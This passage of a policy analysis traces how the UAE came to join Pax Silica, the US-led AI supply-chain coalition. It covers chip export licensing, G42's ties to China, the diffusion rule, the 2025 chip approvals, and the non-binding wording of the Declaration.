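# The UAE's Accession to Pax Silica, the US-Led AI Supply-Chain Coalition

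## The AI supply chain and the parties to the agreement

On 14 January 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Abu Dhabi and became the ninth government to join Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI). Saeed Al Hajeri signed for the UAE and Jacob Helberg for the United States. The ceremony drew notice because two Gulf Arab states and Israel were now in one American-led group. Israel had signed a month earlier and Qatar that same week. Helberg said that having Israel and Qatar in the group "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026).

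Pax Silica is Latin for "silicon peace". Seven governments founded it in Washington in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories to the Declaration by August 2026. Pax Silica aims to build supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI that rely less on China, though the Declaration does not mention China. Helberg has been more explicit, telling Politico, as quoted in Asia Times, that no existing group of countries could meet to discuss "how we compete with China in AI".

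Helberg is the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) calls him the architect of the project. He told a congressional committee in February 2026 that he had come to speak "about survival", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Al Hajeri, a minister of state in the UAE government, led the Emirati delegation to the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026.

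### From ore to model

Training and running an AI model takes buildings full of specialised chips. The supply chain for these chips starts with companies that mine minerals and refiners that purify them. Engineers design a chip, a factory prints it on silicon with machines that very few firms can make, and other factories package it with memory and mount it in servers. The servers go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and fast cables to the outside world. Different countries dominate different steps, and China is most dominant in the early ones.

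China dominates refining more than mining. The International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share of magnet rare earths (the metals in the strong permanent magnets of motors and hard drives) at about 60% of mining, over 90% of refining and almost 95% of magnet production. China also accounts for 99% of primary production of gallium, a metal used in some chips for high-performance computers, telecoms and defence equipment, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987, and American buyers imported only about $15 million worth of the metal in 2025.

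Other countries could refine these minerals, but at a higher cost. The IEA reports that a refining project outside the dominant country costs from 20% to more than 150% extra to build and about 50% extra to run. Investors have put more into new mines than into new refineries, so much of the ore from those mines may still have to go to China for processing.

US officials speak of "coercive dependencies", the State Department's phrase for reliance on a supplier that could cut off supply to apply political pressure. Their case rests on how Beijing has used its market share, since a large share is not coercion in itself. China suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 after two ships collided near disputed islands. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, treats this episode as the first clear demonstration of such pressure. Beijing put export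 controls on gallium in August 2023, banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025. In April 2025 it restricted seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers had to slow or stop production. In October it announced much wider controls, covering even goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, and then suspended that expansion until November 2026.

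The damage such controls could do is harder to estimate. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October measures would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the cars, electronics, weapons and energy equipment that depend on the minerals, and actual losses would presumably be much smaller. One test is the gallium ban, which was in force for most of 2025. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, while the average price rose by about 30%. American buyers apparently found other sellers and paid more. But the few producers outside China supply so little that buyers probably could not have done this for long without Chinese metal reaching them through third countries or from old stocks.

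Energy differs from the other layers of the supply chain because a data centre needs its electricity delivered on site. China generates more electricity than any other country, but this doesn't allow it to cut off power to data centres in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The ability to supply a very large site quickly and cheaply matters more. The campus that the UAE is building with American companies is planned to have five gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

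The United States and its friends have the advantage in chips. American companies lead in chip design and in the software that turns a design into something a factory can make. South Korea leads in memory, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Fabrication of advanced chips depends on Taiwan, whose largest manufacturer, TSMC, had 69.9% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025. *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, 2026), a study from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, cites that share as the measure of China's lag. China is strong in older and simpler chips, and may hold around 30% of world capacity for them by 2030. It is also strong in assembly, and makes more than a third of the world's electronics.

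Byrappa and colleagues divide the supply chain, from mine to finished electronics, into twelve steps and give the advantage to Pax Silica in seven and to China in five. Writing in April 2026, they acknowledge that Taiwan dominates advanced fabrication and advanced packaging, that the Netherlands dominates chipmaking equipment, and that neither had signed the Declaration. The count of seven therefore overstates the coalition's position, since the signatories led in only four of those steps: specialty chemicals, chip design, design software and memory.

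Further along the supply chain, the United States has the strongest position in data centres and AI models, with China second in both. Networks are more contested, because China's Huawei is a major supplier of telecoms equipment. Washington's Clean Network programme of 2020, which Byrappa and colleagues regard as the direct precursor of Pax Silica, enlisted more than sixty countries to keep Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, out of mobile networks, cloud services and undersea cables. In these later layers, American officials worry less about China cutting off supply than about Chinese companies getting hold of American technology, which they try to prevent mainly through export licences.

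### Export licences

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. The department's list of controlled goods includes the most advanced AI chips. To ship these chips to a country where a licence is required, a company applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security and states what it will send, who will receive it and how the buyer will use it. Officials from other departments, including State and Defense, can review the application. The bureau may then grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as requirements for physical security at the site or limits on who may use the machines.

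The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can decide whether a processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan may go to Abu Dhabi.

A buyer in that position has little room to bargain. It can pay for the land, buildings and power supply, but they stand idle until the chips arrive. Chips also age quickly, and the buyer will need permission again to get the next generation or more of the present one. Each application lets American officials ask for concessions, including limits on the buyer's dealings with Chinese suppliers. The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025 follows this logic by tying closer cooperation on critical technologies to what the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes as "a set of joint commitments" to protect them.

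This is also a dependency, and America's partners know it. Before the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the European Commission told member states that it would ask Washington to confirm Europe's access to advanced chips "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The UAE had more reason than the EU to want such confirmation, because it is smaller and has bought from both Washington and Beijing.

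### Why a declaration is not a treaty

The Declaration could not supply such a guarantee, because it is not binding. A government that breaks a treaty violates international law, and the other side may demand redress or suspend its own obligations. Under the US Constitution, a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents make many binding "executive agreements" without it. A non-binding declaration records what governments say they intend to do. Any of them can later do otherwise without breaking the law, though it risks its reputation and the goodwill of the others.

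Diplomats choose their words to signal whether a text is binding. When American negotiators do not want to create obligations, the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises them to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to prefer "should", "intend to" or "expect to". The Declaration uses "intend", "seek" and "endeavor". The European Commission told EU governments that the text was "not legally binding".

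US administrations like non-binding documents because they are quick to conclude. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) quotes a US submission to a United Nations legal body that praises their "flexibility" and minimal procedure. Congress has been warier, and a Senate committee complained that it could see less and less of what presidents were promising abroad. In 2022 Congress required the State Department to send it the more significant non-binding texts, though this reporting does not make them binding.

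A presentation published by the Council of Europe notes that a state making a large commitment up front may prefer a binding agreement, because it raises the chance that the partner will perform. The UAE closely fits this description, since it invests years before the last chip arrives and its signature gives it no legal claim to any chip. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the Declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world that brings no new semiconductor policy. That seems right as a matter of law. Signals can still matter to the officials who decide on licences and investments, and the *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that such texts may carry "significant moral or political weight", but their influence on an official may fade from one year to the next.

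### What the UAE brings and what it lacks

The chart by Byrappa and colleagues does not list the UAE among the main contributors to any of its twelve steps. They still consider the UAE essential, because China's great advantage is the volume it can produce, and matching that volume will take investment on a scale that Gulf states can help to finance. The State Department made a broader case at the signing, calling the UAE "an indispensable partner" and pointing to its role in energy, investment and technological development, as Gulf News' *Major move* reported.

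The energy is cheap, which matters to companies whose data centres run day and night. The capital comes from state funds that invest the country's oil wealth, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that buys into AI and chip companies. The main Emirati partner of the American technology companies is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group whose subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud business. G42 and MGX were both in the delegation that Al Hajeri took to Washington in June, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Government and companies are closely linked in Abu Dhabi, which makes it easier for the state to deliver what its diplomats offer. It also means that American officials who worry about a company's Chinese ties have to raise them with the government.

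The UAE's third asset is its location, though this also carries a risk. The country lies between Europe, South Asia and East Africa, so a data centre there can serve users in all three with little delay. But it also lies on the Gulf, whose only outlet to the sea is the Strait of Hormuz. The strait affects the mineral layer of the supply chain too, because half of the world's seaborne sulphur passes through it, and refiners need sulphuric acid made from sulphur to process copper, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. When the strait closed during the conflict of 2026, the IEA recorded disruption in the markets for sulphur, aluminium and helium.

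The UAE lacks the stages of the supply chain between minerals and servers. It has no factory for advanced chips and no chip designer comparable to Nvidia, so it must import its computing hardware. It is also short of engineers, because it is a small country where most residents are foreign nationals. It has been trying to train and attract them for some years. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Emirati developers have since produced their own language models, including Falcon Arabic, which The National describes as part of an effort to keep Arabic culture from being left behind by systems trained mostly on English. Developers can train such models in Abu Dhabi, but they still need a US government licence for the most advanced chips.

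## US–UAE dealings over AI chips, 2022 to 2025

Before 2023, a company in Abu Dhabi could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without US government approval. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022, out of concern that they would help modernise the Chinese military, but it had not restricted sales to the Gulf. The restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to buy the chips through traders in third countries, or to rent remote access to chips located there. Both seemed possible in the UAE, a re-export hub with close business ties to China.

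The US government did not publicly announce the first restriction. Nvidia disclosed it in a quarterly filing in August 2023, saying officials had told it to get licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, then its main products for training AI models. The requirement covered certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", which Nvidia did not name, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*.

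On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department announced new export rules for advanced chips that covered the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) presented the rules as a reinforcement of the controls on China, but they also extended the licence requirement to several of the lettered groups into which the bureau sorts countries. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, explained that these countries posed a heightened risk of diversion to China, and gave the UAE as an example. In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam among the countries covered, and Israel as an exception.

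The UAE fell under the rule because it was in Country Group D:4, a missile-technology list. The listing also prevented American companies from using a standard exemption to show missile-related drones at an Emirati trade fair, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Because Commerce reused an existing list, it did not have to make any public finding about Emirati data centres.

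Officials still looked for ways to let some chips through. In September 2024 the department began letting data centres in the region apply for "validated end user" status. A centre with that status could receive chips under a general authorisation, according to Freifeld's Reuters report *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. Deciding which Emirati companies to trust was harder, and most of the doubts concerned G42.

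### G42 and China

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and held shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, through an investment fund. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies and that American officials had pressed Emirati leaders to end it.

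In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42 itself. His letter alleged that G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to companies that supported China's military. G42 rejected the allegations. If Commerce had imposed the controls, American suppliers would have needed permission to sell G42 a much wider range of goods, and the company could hardly have kept building data centres with American technology.

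By then G42 had started to cut its ties with China. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 G42 said its fund had sold its Chinese investments, including the ByteDance shares.

Removing Huawei equipment reduced the chance that a Chinese supplier could gain access to a network full of American chips. Selling its Chinese shares gave G42 one less financial reason to please Beijing, though other Abu Dhabi state investors could still invest in China, and some Emirati ties to Chinese AI remained in 2026. Neither step stopped G42 from renting its computers to Chinese customers, and preventing that required someone to check who its customers were.

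### Microsoft as guarantor

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Semafor, *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment*, 2025). The New York Times reported at the time that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of the deal. Microsoft has since said that the US and UAE governments both encouraged its work in the UAE.

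The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies. Microsoft describes it as a "binding framework" that the companies drew up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. They must also follow "know your customer" practices, a banking term for checking who clients are and how they intend to use a service. Microsoft says it consulted Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress and changed the text in response.

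The arrangement gave Washington a guarantor it could penalise. US officials have few ways to punish a company in Abu Dhabi, but Microsoft depends on them for licences and has a great deal to lose under American law. However, Microsoft also owns part of G42 and sells services alongside it, so it has a commercial interest in finding that G42 complies.

The Biden administration accepted enough of this to allow some chip exports to the UAE. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE in those years, and that it accumulated A100, H100 and H200 chips there equivalent to 21,500 A100s. These chips went to Microsoft's own data centres. By the end of 2024, G42 had Microsoft as a partner but no large supply of its own chips.

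### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It was meant to replace much of this case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely, barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, and limited sales to dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE.

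According to the White House (2025), the basic limit for such a country was 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). A government could double the limit to 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count towards the limit, nor did chips in data centres run by especially trusted companies from the United States or its closest allies. Each of these companies could place no more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country subject to the limit.

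A company like G42 could also apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years if it met American security standards. These covered ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes this allowance as separate from the country's limit and open to companies from anywhere except Macau and countries under arms embargoes. The UAE could therefore have received far more than 50,000 chips. It is hard to guess whether G42 would have met the standards a year after Gallagher's letter.

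The administration wanted to stop smuggling and to keep the most advanced AI training in the United States and allied countries. It wrote in its summary that "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". The UAE was among the countries most likely to run into the limits, because it was one of the few with the money and spare energy for very large data centres.

American companies that sold to these countries objected. In February 2025 Smith wrote that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage" in spreading its AI technology, as The National (2025) reported. He compared this to China's rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Huawei had plenty of good, cheap network equipment to export then but few AI chips to spare in 2025. Smith's argument is stronger in the long term, since a government that expects Washington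 to ration its chips will look for another supplier and may stay with it.

The Trump administration sided with the companies. On 13 May 2025, two days before they had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The same day, the bureau warned businesses about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the Chinese alternative to American chips.

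Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, but a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it and that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The administration withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, and Commerce instead discussed formalising the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Republic World (2026).

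The withdrawal helped the UAE less than it helped Poland. Polish buyers again needed no licence, but Emirati buyers still did, because the October 2023 requirement remained and the UAE was still in Country Group D:4. The withdrawal did remove the published limit on how many chips American officials could approve, leaving the two governments to negotiate the number.

### The AI Acceleration Partnership

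On 15 May 2025, during a trip to the Gulf, President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. They also unveiled a framework between their governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site that would start with a one-gigawatt data centre. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. From there, the American companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

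Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced until then. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) reported the estimate the day after the ceremony. The estimate implies two kilowatts of power per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

The US Commerce Department did not say how many chips the UAE could import. The widely repeated figure of 500,000 a year comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. According to the Reuters report, carried by the Malay Mail (2025), a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025, possibly until 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 of them and American companies the rest. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, described the same split and called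 the figure a guaranteed quota.

"Guaranteed" is probably too strong. No number of chips appears in the Commerce announcement or in the passage on the partnership in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026), which mentions "a pathway" for exports to American entities in the UAE and to "trusted UAE entities". The figure fits the plans for the campus, since five years of imports at 500,000 a year would total the 2.5 million chips in Heim's estimate. The negotiators may well have had it in mind. But each shipment still needed a licence, and a quota in a draft would not have obliged Commerce to grant one.

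The security conditions resembled those in the Microsoft agreement, but now the two governments backed them. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion. The governments would work together on know-your-customer checks for anyone using the computers, and they reserved the capacity for American hyperscalers (the few companies that run the world's largest cloud services) and other approved cloud providers. The White House also said the UAE would further align its national security regulations with those of the United States, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

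The UAE also had to invest in the United States. The White House said the country had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its full size, this would mean another five gigawatts in the United States. Some later reports describe the obligation differently. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which relays a Bloomberg story, describes the two sides as matching each other's contributions dollar for dollar. The two measures could require different amounts of investment, because building costs differ between the countries and because money spent on an American chip factory would count towards a dollar match but not towards data-centre capacity.

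The first project under the partnership was Stargate UAE, the part of the campus that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said it would have one gigawatt of capacity, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026. In his 2025 *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, he described it as half of a "dual" investment, with the other half in the United States.

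In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Both governments repeated the figure in their joint statement of January 2026. The pledge extends well beyond AI to other sectors, including energy and manufacturing. It averages $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, which is a lot even for a country with very large state funds. Governments that announce such totals often count investments their funds would have made anyway, and neither side has published a list that would let outsiders check this one.

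### Objections to the partnership

Critics in Washington had mostly supported the diffusion rule or wanted something stricter. Their oldest worry was that chips would be diverted, and Trump administration officials shared it to some extent. Even after the licences of autumn 2025, AFP wrote in *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*, published by The New Arab, that Washington was keen to keep advanced chips from reaching rivals such as China.

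David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that people who worried about smuggling were picturing chips in a briefcase. He said the newest chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh around two tons, and that an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. This is a good answer to concerns about theft, because hardware is hard to steal from a large site with a known address, American operators and regular inspections. Smugglers have more often used small distributors and shell companies.

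Inspectors can count racks without learning who is using them. A Chinese company could train a model in Abu Dhabi through an intermediary without any chip leaving the building. Know-your-customer checks address this, but they depend on customers giving accurate information. G42 has since begun to pilot a tracking system called a Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and lets American partners verify in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg praised it before a House committee and stressed that G42 had adopted it voluntarily. If it works as described, it would address more of the objection than any inspection could, but it is still a pilot and is run by G42 itself.

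The other main objection was that the United States was moving computing power abroad that it ought to keep at home. Whoever has the most computing power can train the strongest models, and a site with 2.5 million B200s would have been among the most powerful in the world. In a serious dispute, Washington could stop sending new chips to Abu Dhabi, but it could not easily recover those already there.

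Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered that the Americans would remain in charge. "American companies will operate the data centers", he said at the unveiling, and would offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region. The matching requirement was meant to address the same concern by having Emirati investors pay for at least one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in the UAE. This is less reassuring if the American data centres would have been built anyway. In 2025 investors were already eager to finance AI data centres in the United States, and developers there often had more trouble finding electricity than money. Emirati funds may therefore have partly replaced other investment, in which case the Abu Dhabi campus would add capacity abroad while only part of the matching capacity in the United States would be additional.

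Supporters also made a case that did not depend on the matching. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Gulf data centres aligned with American firms could outscale China's efforts to spread its own AI in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. In this view, a chip helps the United States more in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, because American firms can use it to win customers whom Chinese companies would otherwise reach. Opponents wanted the chips kept at home because they thought the strongest models would decide the contest with China, while supporters thought market share would decide it and wanted the chips near the customers.

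### The licences of late 2025

Four months passed before the Commerce Department approved any chips, and it began with Microsoft, a company it already knew. Microsoft says that in September 2025 it became the first company to get licences for the UAE under the Trump administration, on the basis of "updated and stringent" safeguards. It disclosed the licences on 3 November in an account of its spending in the country, which it put at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. Just over $7.3 billion of this was for the period to the end of 2025, including the investment in G42 and more than $4.6 billion for data centres.

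The licences let Microsoft ship GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time, with computing power equivalent to 60,400 A100s. That is about 7,500 of the new GPUs, since each does the work of about eight A100s, which date from 2020, by Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a common standard in AI training. Comparing them on another kind of arithmetic would give a different number. Some readers took the 60,400 figure for a count of chips, and the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), also refers to more than 60,000 chips.

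The Associated Press pointed out that the announcement came just after Trump had said Nvidia's top chips would not go to other countries. The licences suggest that in practice this restriction did not apply to American companies' data centres abroad.

The early permits covered chips for American operators in the UAE but none for G42, according to the Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This limits total computing power without specifying which chips the companies must buy, as Varma also makes clear in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

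Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish, and said it would monitor compliance. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) called the decision a milestone and linked it to Emirati investment in American data centres, chip factories and critical minerals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approval as a precedent and a core part of what it calls the administration's "Compute Diplomacy".

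This was a large step for G42. On the same rough conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 280,000 A100s, more than three times the total Microsoft had been permitted to bring into the country under both administrations. Less than two years earlier, a committee chairman had wanted G42 placed under export controls. Xiao later said that G42 had gone through "a journey of over two years" to show it was a reliable partner.

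The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 was reportedly going to get under the plans of May. At Heim's figure of two kilowatts per chip, they would use about 70 megawatts, well below the 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE planned for 2026. Commerce seems to have been releasing chips in instalments and withholding the rest to encourage good behaviour. At the end of 2025 the UAE still needed a licence for every further shipment. Commerce lifted that requirement in July 2026 for the Emirati government and a list of approved companies.

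### Emirati money and the Trump family

While the UAE was negotiating for chips, Emirati investors were doing business with the American president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trumps founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. It issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token, that it promises to redeem for one dollar. On 1 May 2025, two weeks before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, the company announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. A stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the dollars it holds in reserve, so the deal could bring World Liberty tens of millions of dollars a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

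The New York Times examined the chip agreement and the stablecoin deal together in September 2025. It reported that some of the same people were involved in both, but said it had no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The Wall Street Journal reported a larger, undisclosed transaction at the end of January 2026, about two weeks after the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration. It said that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the purchase corruption and demanded that the administration reverse its decision on the chips.

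Trump said he had not known about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest and said his assets were in a trust managed by his children. World Liberty said that the sale had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in it.

The published evidence shows that the payments were made and when, but not that they were made in exchange for chip approvals. Other factors could explain the approvals, since Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI all wanted to expand in the Gulf and the Biden administration had already licensed some exports there. Even without a bargain, an official has a conflict of interest when he has a private reason to favour one side. President Trump was in that position because his family had received $187 million from Sheikh Tahnoon's investors, whether or not he knew of it at the time. Under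 the diffusion rule, anyone could have compared the UAE's chips with a published limit. With the limit gone and the licence conditions secret, outsiders had much less information about why Commerce had approved a particular sale.

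## December 2025: the Pax Silica Declaration and what it says

About three weeks after the Commerce Department approved the first chips for G42, Jacob Helberg hosted the first Pax Silica summit in Washington. On 12 December 2025 the seven founding governments signed the Declaration. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, came as guests. The UAE and the Netherlands also attended but did not sign.

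Some governments sent fairly junior representatives to the founding of what Helberg called a flagship initiative. Australia planned to send senior officials, according to a heavily redacted briefing that its foreign ministry, DFAT, released under freedom-of-information law. Shigeo Yamada, the ambassador in Washington, signed for Japan. A photograph of that signing, in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*, is dated 11 December, so some governments may have signed a day early.

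Several accounts wrongly count the UAE among the founders, including NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) names only the seven founders. The confusion is understandable, because the DFAT briefing lists the UAE and the Netherlands as invitees in the same way as the countries that signed. Washington probably hoped from the start that both would sign.

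Neither the American nor the Emirati government seems to have publicly explained why the UAE waited. The delay lasted only a month and ended when Helberg came to Abu Dhabi, so the two sides may simply have wanted a ceremony there. The Netherlands held out longer, and in April 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reported that the Dutch had chosen to remain outside despite repeated American overtures. The Dutch government had an obvious reason for caution, since its chip-machine maker ASML sells to China and American officials have long pressed for tighter limits on those sales. The UAE had no company like ASML to protect, but it did have business with China to consider.

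### The clauses

The Declaration has twelve short paragraphs and fewer than 500 words. All eighteen of its sentences begin with "we", meaning the governments, and use mild verbs. In nine, the governments only recognise, believe or understand something. In the other nine, they affirm, declare, encourage, support, seek (twice), endeavour, intend and pursue. Readers can test each clause by asking what a government would have to do to break it.

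The clause on technology covers the whole AI supply chain. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner on strategic stacks", or sets of technologies that build on one another. They list software applications, AI models, networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, minerals refining and processing, and energy. The list includes minerals refining but not mining, which fits the pattern of China's dominance. Because the signatories only "encourage" these efforts, they leave most of the work to companies, and it is hard to see how any signatory could break the clause. They also express their belief in "mobilizing" private industry. In a discussion at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in January 2026, Helberg said that the private sector was "in the driver's seat" and that governments would remove hurdles and create incentives.

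Investment security means checking who buys into sensitive companies and infrastructure. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. Helberg gave the example of waking up to read that a partner's biggest port now belonged to a foreign military. The signatories declare a "shared vision" of efforts in this area and intend to cooperate on it, but they do not commit to setting up a screening body or blocking any kind of buyer. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a later copy, changes "cooperating on" investment security to "enhancing" it. The new wording might imply more work at home, but it is still stated as an intention.

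The sentence on access matters most to a country that buys its chips from American companies. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which runs from chips to finished applications. This is the only place in the Declaration where they state what they "will" do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, describes this pledge as a "volte-face" from the diffusion rule and notes that it has no licensing requirements yet.

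Carnegie is right about the change in tone, but the Declaration removed none of the existing licensing requirements, including those for the UAE. It does not define "trusted partner" or state that signing makes a country one. Even if the Commerce Department refused a licence for a buyer in a signatory country, American officials could truthfully say they had made the effort the Declaration calls for.

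In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Anton Leicht read the launch as an offer of a trade. Allies would get to import American software and take part in American AI infrastructure, and the United States would get access to their chip factories, minerals and advanced production. This is a plausible account of what Washington wanted, but the Declaration sets no measurable terms for either half of the trade, so a government that delivers its half first has to trust the other side to do the same.

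The clause on unfair competition concerns overcapacity and dumping. An industry has overcapacity when its factories can make more than they can sell at a price that covers costs. Dumping means selling goods abroad below cost or below their domestic price. Helberg, clearly referring to China, told the Hudson audience that one country had a habit of "sinking the price of commodities whenever competitors arise". This is a serious problem for mineral refining because a new refinery outside China already costs more to build and run than one in China, and a fall in prices can ruin it before it has repaid its investors.

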